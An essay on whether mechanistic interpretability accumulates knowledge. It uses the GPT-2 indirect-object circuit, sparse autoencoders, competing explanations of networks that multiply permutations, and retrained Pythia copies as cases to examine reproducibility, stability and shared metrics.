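# How reproducibility and comparable metrics affect cumulative progress in mechanistic interpretability

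## What it takes for interpretability results to build on one another

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and computations that produce it. It is needed because developers design the training process but do not write the computations that the network learns from it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with 29 authors, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) hope that understanding those computations will let people monitor AI systems for dangerous reasoning and predict how the systems will act in situations nobody has tried.

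Mechanistic interpretability has produced many findings about particular networks, but people disagree about whether these findings add up to growing knowledge, including the researchers who produce them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues complain that researchers often under-report how reproducible their results are. They argue that the field needs common evaluation protocols to mature from "a collection of promising techniques into a cumulative scientific discipline".

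### A sentence about Mary and John

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by present standards, has twelve layers. For each token it keeps a list of 768 numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has twelve attention heads, 144 in total, which move information from one position in the text to another. A component's activations are the numbers it computes while the model reads a particular input. They change with the input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

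Much of the work on GPT-2 small concerns a single task, indirect object identification, in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the incorrect one 99.3% of the time, and the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

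They explain this success with a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. It contains 26 of the 144 heads, and its core works in three steps. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already occurred. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move that information to the end of the sentence and turn the name mover heads' attention away from "John". The name mover heads then copy the name they still attend to, "Mary", into the output.

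The evidence for a story like this comes from intervening in the model. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two inputs, replaces one component's activations on one input with its activations on the other, and measures what happens to the output. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of two prompts about the capitals of France and Italy. A component whose replacement moves the answer from "Paris" towards "Rome" carries something about the country. The method cannot pick up what the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the usual score for a component $k$ as

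$$\Delta_F(k) = F(M(x_{\text{corr}}) \text{ with } a_k^{\text{clean}}) - F(M(x_{\text{corr}}))$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x_{\text{corr}}$ is a corrupted input that lacks the relevant information, $a_k^{\text{clean}}$ stands for the component's activations on the intact input, and $F$ is the researcher's chosen measure of the output, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues ran the swap in the opposite direction, pasting in activations from sentences with three unrelated names and looking for heads whose replacement removed much of this logit difference. They then looked for the heads on which those heads depended, and repeated this step back through the model.

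They tested the finished circuit by replacing every other head's activity with its average over sentences with unrelated names, then running the task again. Mary's lead shrank by 0.46, so the circuit alone keeps 87% of the model's performance. Researchers call this property faithfulness, meaning how closely a proposed circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour.

Faithfulness turned out to be a lenient test. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads at once, performance dropped by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally do this job took it over. A simpler circuit without those backup heads also scored about as well on faithfulness as the full circuit. So they added a harder test, completeness, in which they disabled the same heads in the circuit and in the model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. A search for the worst case found sets of heads for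 which the two differed by as much as 3.09, nearly all of Mary's lead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit fails in these cases.

Heads are a convenient unit because the architecture supplies them, but a single head or neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which works as long as few concepts are active at a time. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in a network's activity that each stand for one concept. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network. Its encoder turns the activations into a long list of feature strengths, almost all of them zero, and its decoder approximately rebuilds the activations from the few that are not. The features an SAE has learned make up its dictionary. The standard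 release for GPT-2 small, by Joseph Bloom, has 24,576 features per dictionary, 32 times the width of the residual stream. Each feature has an automatically written label, and anyone can browse them on the Neuronpedia website.

### Getting the same result twice

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes reproduction, which means getting consistent results from the same data and code, from replication, which means getting consistent results on the same question from new data. Rerunning the code that Wang and colleagues published would be an attempt at reproduction, while writing new sentences and code to test again which attention heads matter would be an attempt at replication.

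Interpretability adds a complication, because many of its methods involve chance. An SAE starts from random weights, and a search for a circuit runs on a random sample of sentences. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Rerunning a study with its original seed can therefore succeed perfectly and still say little, since the result might have come out differently with another seed. Barez and colleagues call the missing property stability, the robustness of a finding to changes that should not affect it, such as the seed, small settings or a paraphrase of the input. For seeds they propose running the method $K$ times and averaging the similarity between every pair of outputs:

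$$S = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i < j} \text{sim}(R_i, R_j)$$

Here $S$ is the stability score and $R_i$ is the set of features or circuits from run $i$. The formula does not specify $\text{sim}$, the measure of similarity, so two teams' stability scores may not be comparable.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) shows that a result can be reproducible without being stable across new samples. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran GPT-2 small on 300 sentences of the Mary-and-John type and looked for which of Bloom's features were more active when the model failed. The top feature was 17,491, whose label concerns cryptographic keys. It was almost inactive except in sentences where the person hands over "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those 45 sentences, compared with 19 of the other 255. A concept from computer security seemed to be interfering with the handling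 of names, but switching the feature off did not help (accuracy on the "keys" sentences went from 6.7% to 4.4%). When they drew new sentences with five different seeds, feature 17,491 came top in only one run, although the model failed on between 75% and 93% of "keys" sentences in every run. Rerunning their code with the original seed will therefore find feature 17,491 again without testing whether it matters.

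That experiment kept GPT-2 small and the dictionary fixed and changed only the sample of sentences, so the variation came from the tool. Results can also vary when the network itself is retrained. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that share one training recipe and differ from one another only in their random seed. All six solve the Mary-and-John task with 98.9% to 99.8% accuracy. He and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of heads whose activations, when transplanted from another sentence, make the model give that sentence's answer. GPT-2 small needs three heads, while the other five models need two each. At a stricter threshold of 95% success, those five also differ among themselves, with some needing two heads and others three.

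The two kinds of variation call for different responses. If a tool gives two answers about one unchanged network, at least one answer is incomplete, and the remedy is a better tool or more data. But both answers can be right when two training runs produce different mechanisms, and the difference is then a discovery. The National Academies' committee considered a failed replication helpful when it exposes an unknown source of variability, but warned that telling helpful failures from unhelpful ones takes time and money. Researchers can therefore learn little from comparing two models until someone has run the tool several times on one of them.

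### Putting two results on one scale

Even if the field's results were repeatable, researchers would still need a measure of whether an explanation is correct, because some methods give the same wrong answer every time. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and others showing that some popular techniques for highlighting which parts of an input a network relies on produce highlights that depend on neither the network nor its training data. Those highlights would pass any stability test. To choose between two decent explanations, researchers need to apply the same measure of correctness to both.

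Even a simple question, such as how well GPT-2 small does the Mary-and-John task, can get very different answers depending on the measure. Wang and colleagues report that the model prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gives the right name an average probability of 49%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model generate text freely and count a success only if the first word is the right name, which gives 79.7%. Under that rule, the model fails whenever it starts with another word, even if it rates Mary far above John. All three figures are legitimate. But Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their 79.7% as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, although neither of the earlier study's headline figures, 99.3% and 49%, measures the same kind of accuracy.

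Circuits have the same problem. Wang and colleagues report that the circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, and He and colleagues report three. These results do not contradict each other, because Wang and colleagues count the heads that keep the task working when the rest are removed, including backups, while He and colleagues count the fewest heads needed to transplant the answer. Still, a newcomer who asks how big the circuit is will get both numbers. Lan and colleagues add that the choice of $F$ in the patching formula, such as logits or probabilities, can change which components appear most important.

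The argument that interpretability accumulates poorly rests on two requirements. Researchers must be able to reproduce a finding to build on it, and they must be able to measure two findings on one scale to decide between them. Without reproducibility, descriptive work starts over. Someone who trains a new SAE on GPT-2 small and gets different features cannot reuse Bloom's 24,576 labels. Without a common scale, conflicting explanations remain in the literature unresolved, as when two peer-reviewed studies explained the same small network in conflicting ways until a third found both partly right. Without either, researchers spend effort debunking results that looked convincing. Sharkey and colleagues mention a case in which annotators read very different meanings into the same directions inside BERT, depending on which dataset the example sentences came from.

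Each step of the argument is plausible, but how much it explains is an empirical question. Duplicate labelling and debunking happen in every science. They would matter here only if they took up an unusually large share of the effort, and nobody has measured that share.

### Why some fields move fast

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023), a statistician at Stanford, attributes the recent speed of machine learning to three practices that matured together. Researchers share their data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and take part in open challenges, where everyone works on the same task and a public leaderboard ranks the entries by a single metric. When all three take almost no effort, a researcher can hear of a result, rerun it within minutes, change something and post a new score. Donoho calls this frictionless reproducibility.

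He considers shared data, shared code and a challenge all indispensable, and describes what happens when one is missing. In a contest with secret code, like the Netflix prize of 2009, everyone learns who won but nobody can build on the winner's methods. In much clinical research the data are private, so researchers have no common dataset. When data and code are shared but there is no challenge, researchers have no defined task, so they explore and report what they saw.

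Much interpretability work is already easy to reproduce. The weights of GPT-2 small are public, Wang and colleagues published their code, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi released their sentences and the full table of activations from an experiment that takes about ten minutes on a laptop. But researchers have no number that measures whether an explanation of a network's insides is correct, because nobody knows the correct explanation beforehand. In image recognition, researchers drop a bad idea when it fails to improve accuracy on the test images, however good it sounded. Interpretability researchers who work in the same quick, experimental style lack the check that made that style safe in image recognition.

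Researchers can try to create the check by building test networks with a known answer, and several groups have built similar benchmarks. But researchers can't be sure which algorithm a test network learned if they train it in the ordinary way, and if they force a chosen algorithm into it, it may no longer resemble the networks people care about.

In the meantime, researchers validate their claims piecemeal. Sharkey and colleagues write that "conflating hypotheses with conclusions has regrettably been commonplace" in interpretability. They list ways to test a hypothesis, such as using it to predict when a component will be active, explain an odd failure, or build a working replacement part by hand. The most demanding test is to beat rival methods at a practical task, and they say researchers seldom run it except on tasks picked to suit themselves. They also note that researchers have not agreed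 on which networks to study in depth, as geneticists did with the fruit fly. The ideal network would be open, inexpensive to use and available in several copies trained from different seeds. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and the ability to predict, based on judgement rather than measurement. None passes on all three, and SAEs fail outright on reproducibility.

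Donoho's account deserves some suspicion too. His main evidence is the history of machine learning, but he acknowledges that the three practices spread there alongside enormous investment in staff and computing. One of his own examples also weakens his case. By his account, the contest for predicting protein structures had all three practices for three decades and brought gradual improvement. The best-known jump came when DeepMind entered with what he calls overwhelming computational resources. Gelman (2024), in *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning*, a reply to Donoho, agrees that easier reproduction helps, even in small doses, but points out that people can do bad science openly and in good faith, and that competitions are narrow. He also finds it hard to believe that science became truly empirical only once leaderboards existed. *The emerging science of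 machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarises the case made by critics of benchmarks, who add that competitors learn to exploit the test.

Another diagnosis is that interpretability lacks theory more than it lacks common metrics. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that people often call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its practitioners have not settled the basic questions. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) claims that fields with laws and principles to test have tended to progress faster. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a satisfying formal definition of a feature. If the lack of theory is the main obstacle, adopting a common score for features now would mostly reward agreement about something undefined. Both diagnoses could be true, but they suggest different next steps.

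### Results that accumulated anyway

Some findings on the Mary-and-John task built on earlier work, which would count against the argument if they had done so without any shared measure. Two of the heads in the circuit Wang and colleagues found are induction heads, which earlier researchers had described in 2021. An induction head recognises that a token has occurred before and looks up what came after it. In this circuit, the heads unexpectedly mark where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues recognised them by running a published test on random repeated tokens, so the studies did share a measure, though it tested for only one kind of component and had no leaderboard.

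Later work built on the circuit. McDougall and others studied one of the heads that Wang and colleagues had found pushing against the right answer, and described it as a copy-suppression head. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) analyzes the task in terms of SAE features. The result agrees closely with the circuit of heads and adds a distinction that earlier studies had missed, between sentences that begin "When Mary and John" and sentences that begin "When John and Mary". By October 2026 the circuit was also being used to test new methods. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) introduces a method for measuring how heads compensate for one another and tests it on the published circuit, because the roles of its heads were already settled.

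Nobody in this chain ranked the circuit against a competitor on a common score. That counts against the strong version of Donoho's claim, that accumulation stalls without a competitive challenge. It doesn't count against the part about repeatability, since all of these researchers could load the same network and found the heads doing much what the 2022 study had described. Interpretability seems to have less influence outside the field. According to a study by Mosbach and others, cited in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas and seldom credit them with changing how they train, design or evaluate models.

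The chain of results also depends on everybody using the same trained copy of GPT-2 small. The label "head 6 in layer 9" identifies a known name mover only in that copy. The five retrained copies that He and colleagues examined do the task just as accurately with a smaller set of heads, and anyone who wants to know whether they also have name movers, inhibition heads and backups has to start the search again.

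## Two explanations of one small network that multiplies permutations

Later researchers accepted the first description of the Mary-and-John circuit and added to it. The two explanations of the small network conflicted, and it took a third team to reconcile them, partly by scoring explanations on a common scale.

### The task and the network

A permutation of five items rearranges them among five places, and there are 120 ways to do this. Carrying out one permutation after another gives another permutation, called their product. Suppose $x$ swaps the items in places 1 and 2, and $y$ swaps the items in places 2 and 3. Doing $x$ and then $y$ moves the item in place 1 to place 3, the item in place 2 to place 1 and the item in place 3 to place 2, and leaves the other two alone. The order matters, since doing $y$ first would move the item in place 1 to place 2 instead. Mathematicians call the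 120 permutations, together with this operation, the group S5. The 720 permutations of six items form S6.

The network receives two permutations and has to name their product. For S5 that makes 14,400 possible questions, of which 40% serve as training data. Each permutation reaches the network as one of 120 arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input reveals that the labels stand for rearrangements. The network has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. In effect, neuron $i$ stores one number $l_i(x)$ for every possible left input and one number $r_i(y)$ for every possible right input. It adds the two and applies a ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. The output stage then gives each candidate answer $z$ a logit:

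$$\text{logit}(z \mid x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{128} u_i(z)\,\max\bigl(0,\; l_i(x) + r_i(y)\bigr)$$

Here $u_i(z)$ is the weight that connects neuron $i$ to candidate $z$. Some versions also add a constant for each candidate.

The network first memorises its training examples and fails on all others. Much later it starts to answer the unseen ones too, usually perfectly. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. By then the network must have some general method for multiplying permutations. Researchers can read every weight, run every possible input and draw on a century of mathematics about the task, so an explanation should be easier to check for this network than for almost any other.

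### The first account: multiplying matrices

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explains the network's method with representation theory, the study of groups through matrices. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation: $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$.

The smallest useful example is the sign, whose matrices have a single entry. A permutation is even or odd according to the number of swaps needed to build it. Its sign is +1 if it is even and −1 if it is odd, and the sign of a product is the product of the signs. In the example above, $x$ and $y$ are single swaps with sign −1, so their product has sign +1. This rules out the 60 odd candidates but doesn't distinguish among the 60 even ones. For that the network needs a larger representation. The "standard" representation of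 S5 gives every permutation a different 4×4 matrix. It is irreducible, meaning it doesn't split into smaller representations.

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network computes the product in three steps:

1. The stored numbers $l_i$ and $r_i$ turn the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. The hidden layer multiplies these to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. For each candidate $c$, the output stage computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $c$.

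The trace is largest when the matrix inside it is the identity, which happens when $c$ equals $ab$. For the standard representation, the trace is the number of items a permutation leaves in place, minus one. So each candidate's score is the number of items that it and the true product send to the same place, minus one. The right answer scores 4. In the example, the candidate that moves nothing matches the true product only on items 4 and 5, so it scores 1.

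Chughtai and colleagues drew their evidence mainly from a detailed study of one S5 network. A combination of the sign and standard traces explained 84.8% of the variation in its logits. Replacing the real logits with that combination lowered the loss, the error that training tries to minimise, by 70%. The stored numbers varied in only 17 independent directions out of a possible 120, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of a 4×4 matrix. Of the 128 neurons, 119 dealt with the standard representation, seven dealt with the sign and two never fired. The researchers could also read the matrix $\rho(ab)$ off the hidden layer almost exactly. Deleting the part of the neurons' activity that corresponds to this matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing.

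They trained 50 networks on S5 with different seeds, and repeated their summary measurements on seven groups, with four seeds each and two architectures. The networks differed in which representations they used and how many, but all seemed to follow the three steps. They concluded that studying a single network isn't enough, and advised other researchers to check their findings on many.

### The second account: sorting into cosets

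Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated this set-up and trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. They noticed in a histogram that one neuron's stored numbers took only a few distinct values. All the permutations with the same value belonged to the same coset. A subgroup is a set of permutations in which combining any two members gives another member, such as all the permutations that leave item 1 in place. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup, such as all the permutations that send item 1 to place 5. The five possible destinations of item 1 divide S5 into five cosets of 24 permutations each.

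The simplest example uses the sign of a permutation. The even permutations form a subgroup, and the odd ones are its other coset. Suppose a neuron has $l(x)$ equal to the sign of $x$ and $r(y)$ equal to minus the sign of $y$. If the inputs have the same parity, the two numbers cancel and the neuron is silent. If the left input is even and the right one odd, the sum is 2 and the neuron fires. If the left is odd and the right even, the sum is −2, which the ReLU sets to zero. The neuron therefore fires only when the product is odd, but one of its three silent cases also has an odd product. A second neuron with the signs reversed fires in that case.

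Other neurons do the same job for larger sets of cosets. Stander and colleagues give an example of a neuron that tests whether the product sends 1 to 5:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left number, if the left input sends 1 to this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right number, if the right input sends this place to 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the left input sends 1 to 2 and the right input sends 2 to 5, the numbers are 2 and −2, which cancel, and the product sends 1 to 5. If the right input sends 4 to 5 instead, the sum is 4, so the neuron fires, and the product sends 1 somewhere else. Again, the ReLU outputs zero for negative sums, so a mirror-image neuron is needed to detect them. The firing of a neuron of this kind is best read as a sign that item 1 is certainly not in place 5. There are 25 combinations of an item and a place, and knowing whether each item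 is in each place identifies the product.

To find out how common such neurons were, Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S5 and all 1,455 subgroups of S6 for the one whose cosets best accounted for each neuron's stored numbers. More than 99.2% of neurons matched a subgroup to some degree, and the vast majority matched almost perfectly. When they deleted the neurons that matched no subgroup, 126 of the 128 S5 networks lost no accuracy, and the other two fell to 98% and 99%.

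### Why the evidence did not settle the question

Stander and colleagues could now compare the two explanations directly. They checked each piece of the earlier evidence and found that most of it fitted both. Chughtai and colleagues had found that the logits followed the traces of matrices. But a network that counts the cosets shared by the true product and a candidate would also produce this pattern, because for the standard representation that count is the number of items the two permutations send to the same place. The stored numbers looked like pieces of one representation, but numbers that are constant on cosets can also be built from only a few representations.

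The deletion experiments were no more decisive. The network's last step is linear, so the hidden layer must carry information about the product whatever method the network uses. Removing that information should ruin the network's performance under either explanation.

Stander and colleagues could not replicate two of the earlier findings. Except for the sign of the permutation, they found no evidence of stored matrices or of neurons multiplying them. They also listed observations that the matrix account didn't predict, such as the match with cosets. Neurons for the same coset had very similar output weights (an average correlation of 0.81), while neurons for related cosets had unrelated ones. They concluded that these networks use cosets and that the matrix account of them is wrong. They write that understanding why the two interpretations diverged "required extensive effort", even though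 both studies used the same task and architecture, the code was public, and they could discuss the work with Chughtai.

Their strongest evidence came from testing the coset account's predictions about how certain interventions would affect the networks. If the computation depends on whether two numbers cancel, flipping the sign of both should do no harm, but flipping only one should do severe damage. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should help, because negative sums would no longer become zero. All three predictions held. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, ran the same interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, that group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so a network can't solve the task by sorting numbers into cosets.

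| Intervention | Accuracy, S5 | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange left and right stored numbers | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Flip the sign of the left only | 0% | 0% |
| Absolute value in place of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with average +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with average −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention pushed both kinds of network in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was only weak evidence for it, because networks that use a different method pass too. Wu and colleagues also explain the absolute value result without cosets. A ReLU is half the input plus half its absolute value, and in their account of these networks the input half sums to zero across neurons. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the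 hidden layer's activity, which makes a correct network more confident.

### What both accounts had missed

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and studied how the neurons work together. Their central finding concerns what they call a $\rho$-set, a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation shuffle among themselves. For the standard representation, the smallest such set has five vectors, one for each item, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions.

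In that case their circuit comes down to five numbers, $a_1$ to $a_5$, one for each place. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example from Stander and colleagues are one such list. The circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 combinations of an item $i$ and a final place $j$. It takes the number for the place to which $x$ sends $i$, and subtracts the number for the place that $y$ sends to $j$. If the result is positive, the neuron fires and lowers the logits of the candidates that send $i$ to $j$ relative to the others. Adding up the 25 neurons gives each candidate $z$ the score

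$$\text{score}(z) = C - \sum_{i=1}^{5} \max\bigl(0,\; a_{x(i)} - a_{y^{-1}(z(i))}\bigr)$$

where $x(i)$ is the place to which $x$ sends $i$, $y^{-1}(j)$ is the place that $y$ sends to $j$, and $C$ is the same for every candidate. For the correct answer the two places are always the same, so there is no penalty. For a wrong answer they differ for at least two items. The differences sum to zero over the five items, so if the five numbers are all different, at least one difference must be positive and the candidate loses points. With $x$ and $y$ from the first example, the candidate that moves nothing loses 4 points, all of them from item 2.

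This scheme doesn't need mirror-image neurons, since every wrong answer incurs a penalty somewhere. Chughtai and colleagues were right that a neuron's stored numbers come from a single representation, and Stander and colleagues were right that these numbers are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues prove that stored numbers with both properties must come from a $\rho$-set. Neither earlier team had explained how the neurons combine. All 25 neurons must be present, share the same five numbers and have matching output weights. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the ReLU step as a black box, and the coset account left open which values the neurons should take.

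The new account also solved a puzzle from the first study, in which networks learned the standard representation much more often than "sign-standard", although both use 4×4 matrices. The smallest $\rho$-set for sign-standard has ten vectors, so a complete circuit needs 100 of the 128 available neurons, compared with 25 for the standard representation. Chughtai and colleagues had ranked representations by how often networks learned them, and their ranking matches the order of the sizes of the smallest $\rho$-sets.

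The two accounts were therefore incomplete in different ways but compatible for single neurons. This case is milder than the non-identifiability that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows in other small networks, where incompatible explanations all pass the same tests.

### Scoring an explanation by what it guarantees

A more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more accurate, so Wu and colleagues needed a way to show that theirs was better. They used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which tested it on 151 small transformers. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee how well it performs with less work than testing it on every input.

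In practice, researchers turn the explanation into a program that reads the network's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy. The program has to be sound, meaning its bound can never exceed the true accuracy, even if the explanation is false. A program that always returns 0% is sound and instant, but it is useless. A program that tries all 14,400 questions returns the exact accuracy without using any understanding of the network. A good explanation should give a bound close to the exact figure in less time. *Evaluating Explanations* uses the tightness of the bound to measure an explanation's accuracy and the compactness of the proof to measure its simplicity, and notes a trade-off between the two. The 151 transformers showed the same trade-off, with shorter proofs giving looser bounds.

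For the $\rho$-set account, the program works as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It computes the margin by which the correct answer beats the best wrong answer in the idealised network. The score above depends only on how a candidate differs from the correct answer, so this margin is the same for every question, and one run of the network is enough to find it.
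3. For each question, it computes an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can stray from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the questions for which the margin is larger than that limit. The real network must get all of these right.

On the 100 S5 networks this took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for trying every question. The time matters only as a proxy for how much the explanation compresses the network, and it excludes the work of finding the explanation. For each network, Wu and colleagues ran an automated search for the $\rho$-sets several times and kept the result with the best bound, which was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks.

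A similar program based on the coset account returned a bound of 0% for every network. This result calls for caution because Wu and colleagues wrote the programs for both their own explanation and this rival one. Wherever the coset account left something open, such as the exact output weights, the program had to assume the worst, and these worst cases outweighed the margin. Wu and colleagues also trained extra networks without the constants added to each logit, which the coset account doesn't mention, but the bound stayed at 0%. They concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary, and that turning an informal explanation into a program is an informal step. There was no program for the matrix account, and it's hard to see what one would compute, since the account doesn't specify what happens inside the ReLU.

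So a high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bound of zero is only weak evidence against it. The coset account has a bound of zero even though much of its description of individual neurons is true. Interventions can refute an explanation but do little to confirm it, so the two kinds of test work best together.

### The other 55 networks

Most of the remaining 55 networks got bounds far below 95%. Wu and colleagues inspected all 100 networks and found that 45 don't have the structure they describe. The average bound was 91.7% for the 55 networks that do have it and 50.4% for all 100, so the other 45 must have got bounds close to zero. About ten of the networks below 95% do have the structure.

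The networks that don't fit still multiply permutations almost perfectly. In some, the numbers $a_1$ to $a_5$ vary from neuron to neuron. These networks have higher loss and larger weights than the others, which suggests that training got stuck in a worse solution. In others, some of the 25 combinations have no neuron, and Wu and colleagues speculate that the network approximates the full sum with fewer terms. They don't claim to understand either kind. A larger share of networks failed to fit for other groups, with 48% for the permutations of four items (S4) and 78% for the even permutations of five items (A5).

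These failures are the best argument for the measure. In all the networks Wu and colleagues examined, the stored numbers come from a single representation and are constant on cosets, so the properties the two earlier teams identified don't distinguish the networks that follow the $\rho$-set scheme from those that don't. Wu and colleagues say they discovered the gap in their own understanding by trying and failing to get a guarantee.

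The 45 networks that don't fit the explanation are also an example of variation in the network rather than in the tool. Training runs that differed only in their random starting weights produced networks that combine their neurons differently. Anyone who studied a single S5 network in depth had a good chance of picking one that the best current explanation doesn't cover.

Later theoretical papers address part of what the earlier explanations share. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, prove that for any finite group, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate). The neuron's left, right and output weights line up much as Wu and colleagues had observed. The proof covers a simplified network that squares its inputs instead of applying a ReLU and trains on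 the whole multiplication table. Its full account of how neurons combine covers only groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, which excludes S5. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extend the task to longer sequences and prove that two-layer networks learn it one representation at a time. Both papers cite all three earlier studies as parts of one line of work, so the dispute didn't stop results from accumulating.

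### What resolved the conflict, and where the method stops

The conflict was visible because both studies used the same set-up. If Stander and colleagues had studied a different group or architecture, readers could have accepted both accounts by concluding that different networks use different methods. Lan and colleagues use the case to argue for auditing standards in interpretability.

The set-up wasn't enough to resolve the conflict, and the shared measure deserves only part of the credit for resolving it. Wu and colleagues found the $\rho$-sets by working through the weights step by step, and they guessed one key relation by analogy with earlier research on modular addition. The measure later gave them evidence that their explanation was better than the coset account, and it exposed the networks their explanation didn't cover. A leaderboard of bounds would have shown later teams what was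 left to explain, though it wouldn't have produced the idea.

The method is also hard to apply to larger networks such as language models. Even the fast program runs through all 14,400 inputs to check how far the real network differs from the ideal one. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it has about 2.5 billion possible two-token inputs. Text also usually has no single correct next word, whereas every multiplication of permutations has one correct answer. Wu and colleagues tried to bound the loss of their S5 networks, which depends on the network's confidence as well as its accuracy, but got no meaningful result.

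Guarantees are possible for larger models when the claim is narrower. He and colleagues, who compared GPT-2 small with five retrained versions, also examined two language models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters that recall a set of facts without error. They certified that the circuit has exactly two heads in one model and three in the other. This settles the size of each circuit but not what its parts compute, which is the question the permutation teams disagreed on.

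## Attention heads compared across retrained copies of a model

Wu and colleagues could train a hundred permutation networks because each took little compute, and they found that 45 of them didn't fit the best explanation. Language models take far more compute to train, and most findings about them come from a single trained copy. Such a finding could apply to the architecture in general or only to that training run, and researchers have to look inside other copies to tell which.

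Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats this as a sampling problem. Psychologists study a sample of people to learn about people in general. Interpretability researchers usually want to learn about networks in general, but they seldom specify which networks their sample represents. Trott defines a model instance, $m_{A,\theta,D}$, as a system with a particular architecture $A$, initial parameters $\theta$ and training data $D$. GPT-2 small as OpenAI released it is one instance, and retraining it from new starting weights produces another.

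Researchers need a criterion for deciding whether two copies of a model contain the same head, because a head's label doesn't provide one. "Head 5.1" means head 1 in layer 5, counting both from zero. The "1" is arbitrary because all the heads in a layer read the same residual stream and add their outputs back to it, so swapping two of them, weights included, doesn't change the network's behaviour. The layer number carries some information, since a head in layer 5 can use only what earlier layers have written to the stream.

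Trott borrows a solution from neurophysiology, where researchers classify cells across animals whose wiring differs, and proposes five kinds of correspondence:

- **Function:** heads in both instances pass the same test for doing a job.
- **Position:** they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- **Development:** they appear at the same point in training.
- **Relations:** they connect to other components in the same way, as induction heads do with heads that attend to the previous token.
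- **Configuration:** their weights occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights.

Trott considers function the only criterion on which two heads must match to count as the same kind of thing, but matches on the other criteria make that conclusion more credible.

### Heads that attend to the previous token

Testing these correspondences requires many copies of one model. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) provided copies of Pythia, a family of open language models trained on about 300 billion tokens. They trained nine new copies at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and released 154 checkpoints (saved states) from each run. Their seeds change both the starting weights and how documents are packed into batches, so a difference between copies could come from either.

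Copies of the same size reach similar accuracy but don't give the same answers. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, their agreement settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs were outliers, and both had spikes in error during training.

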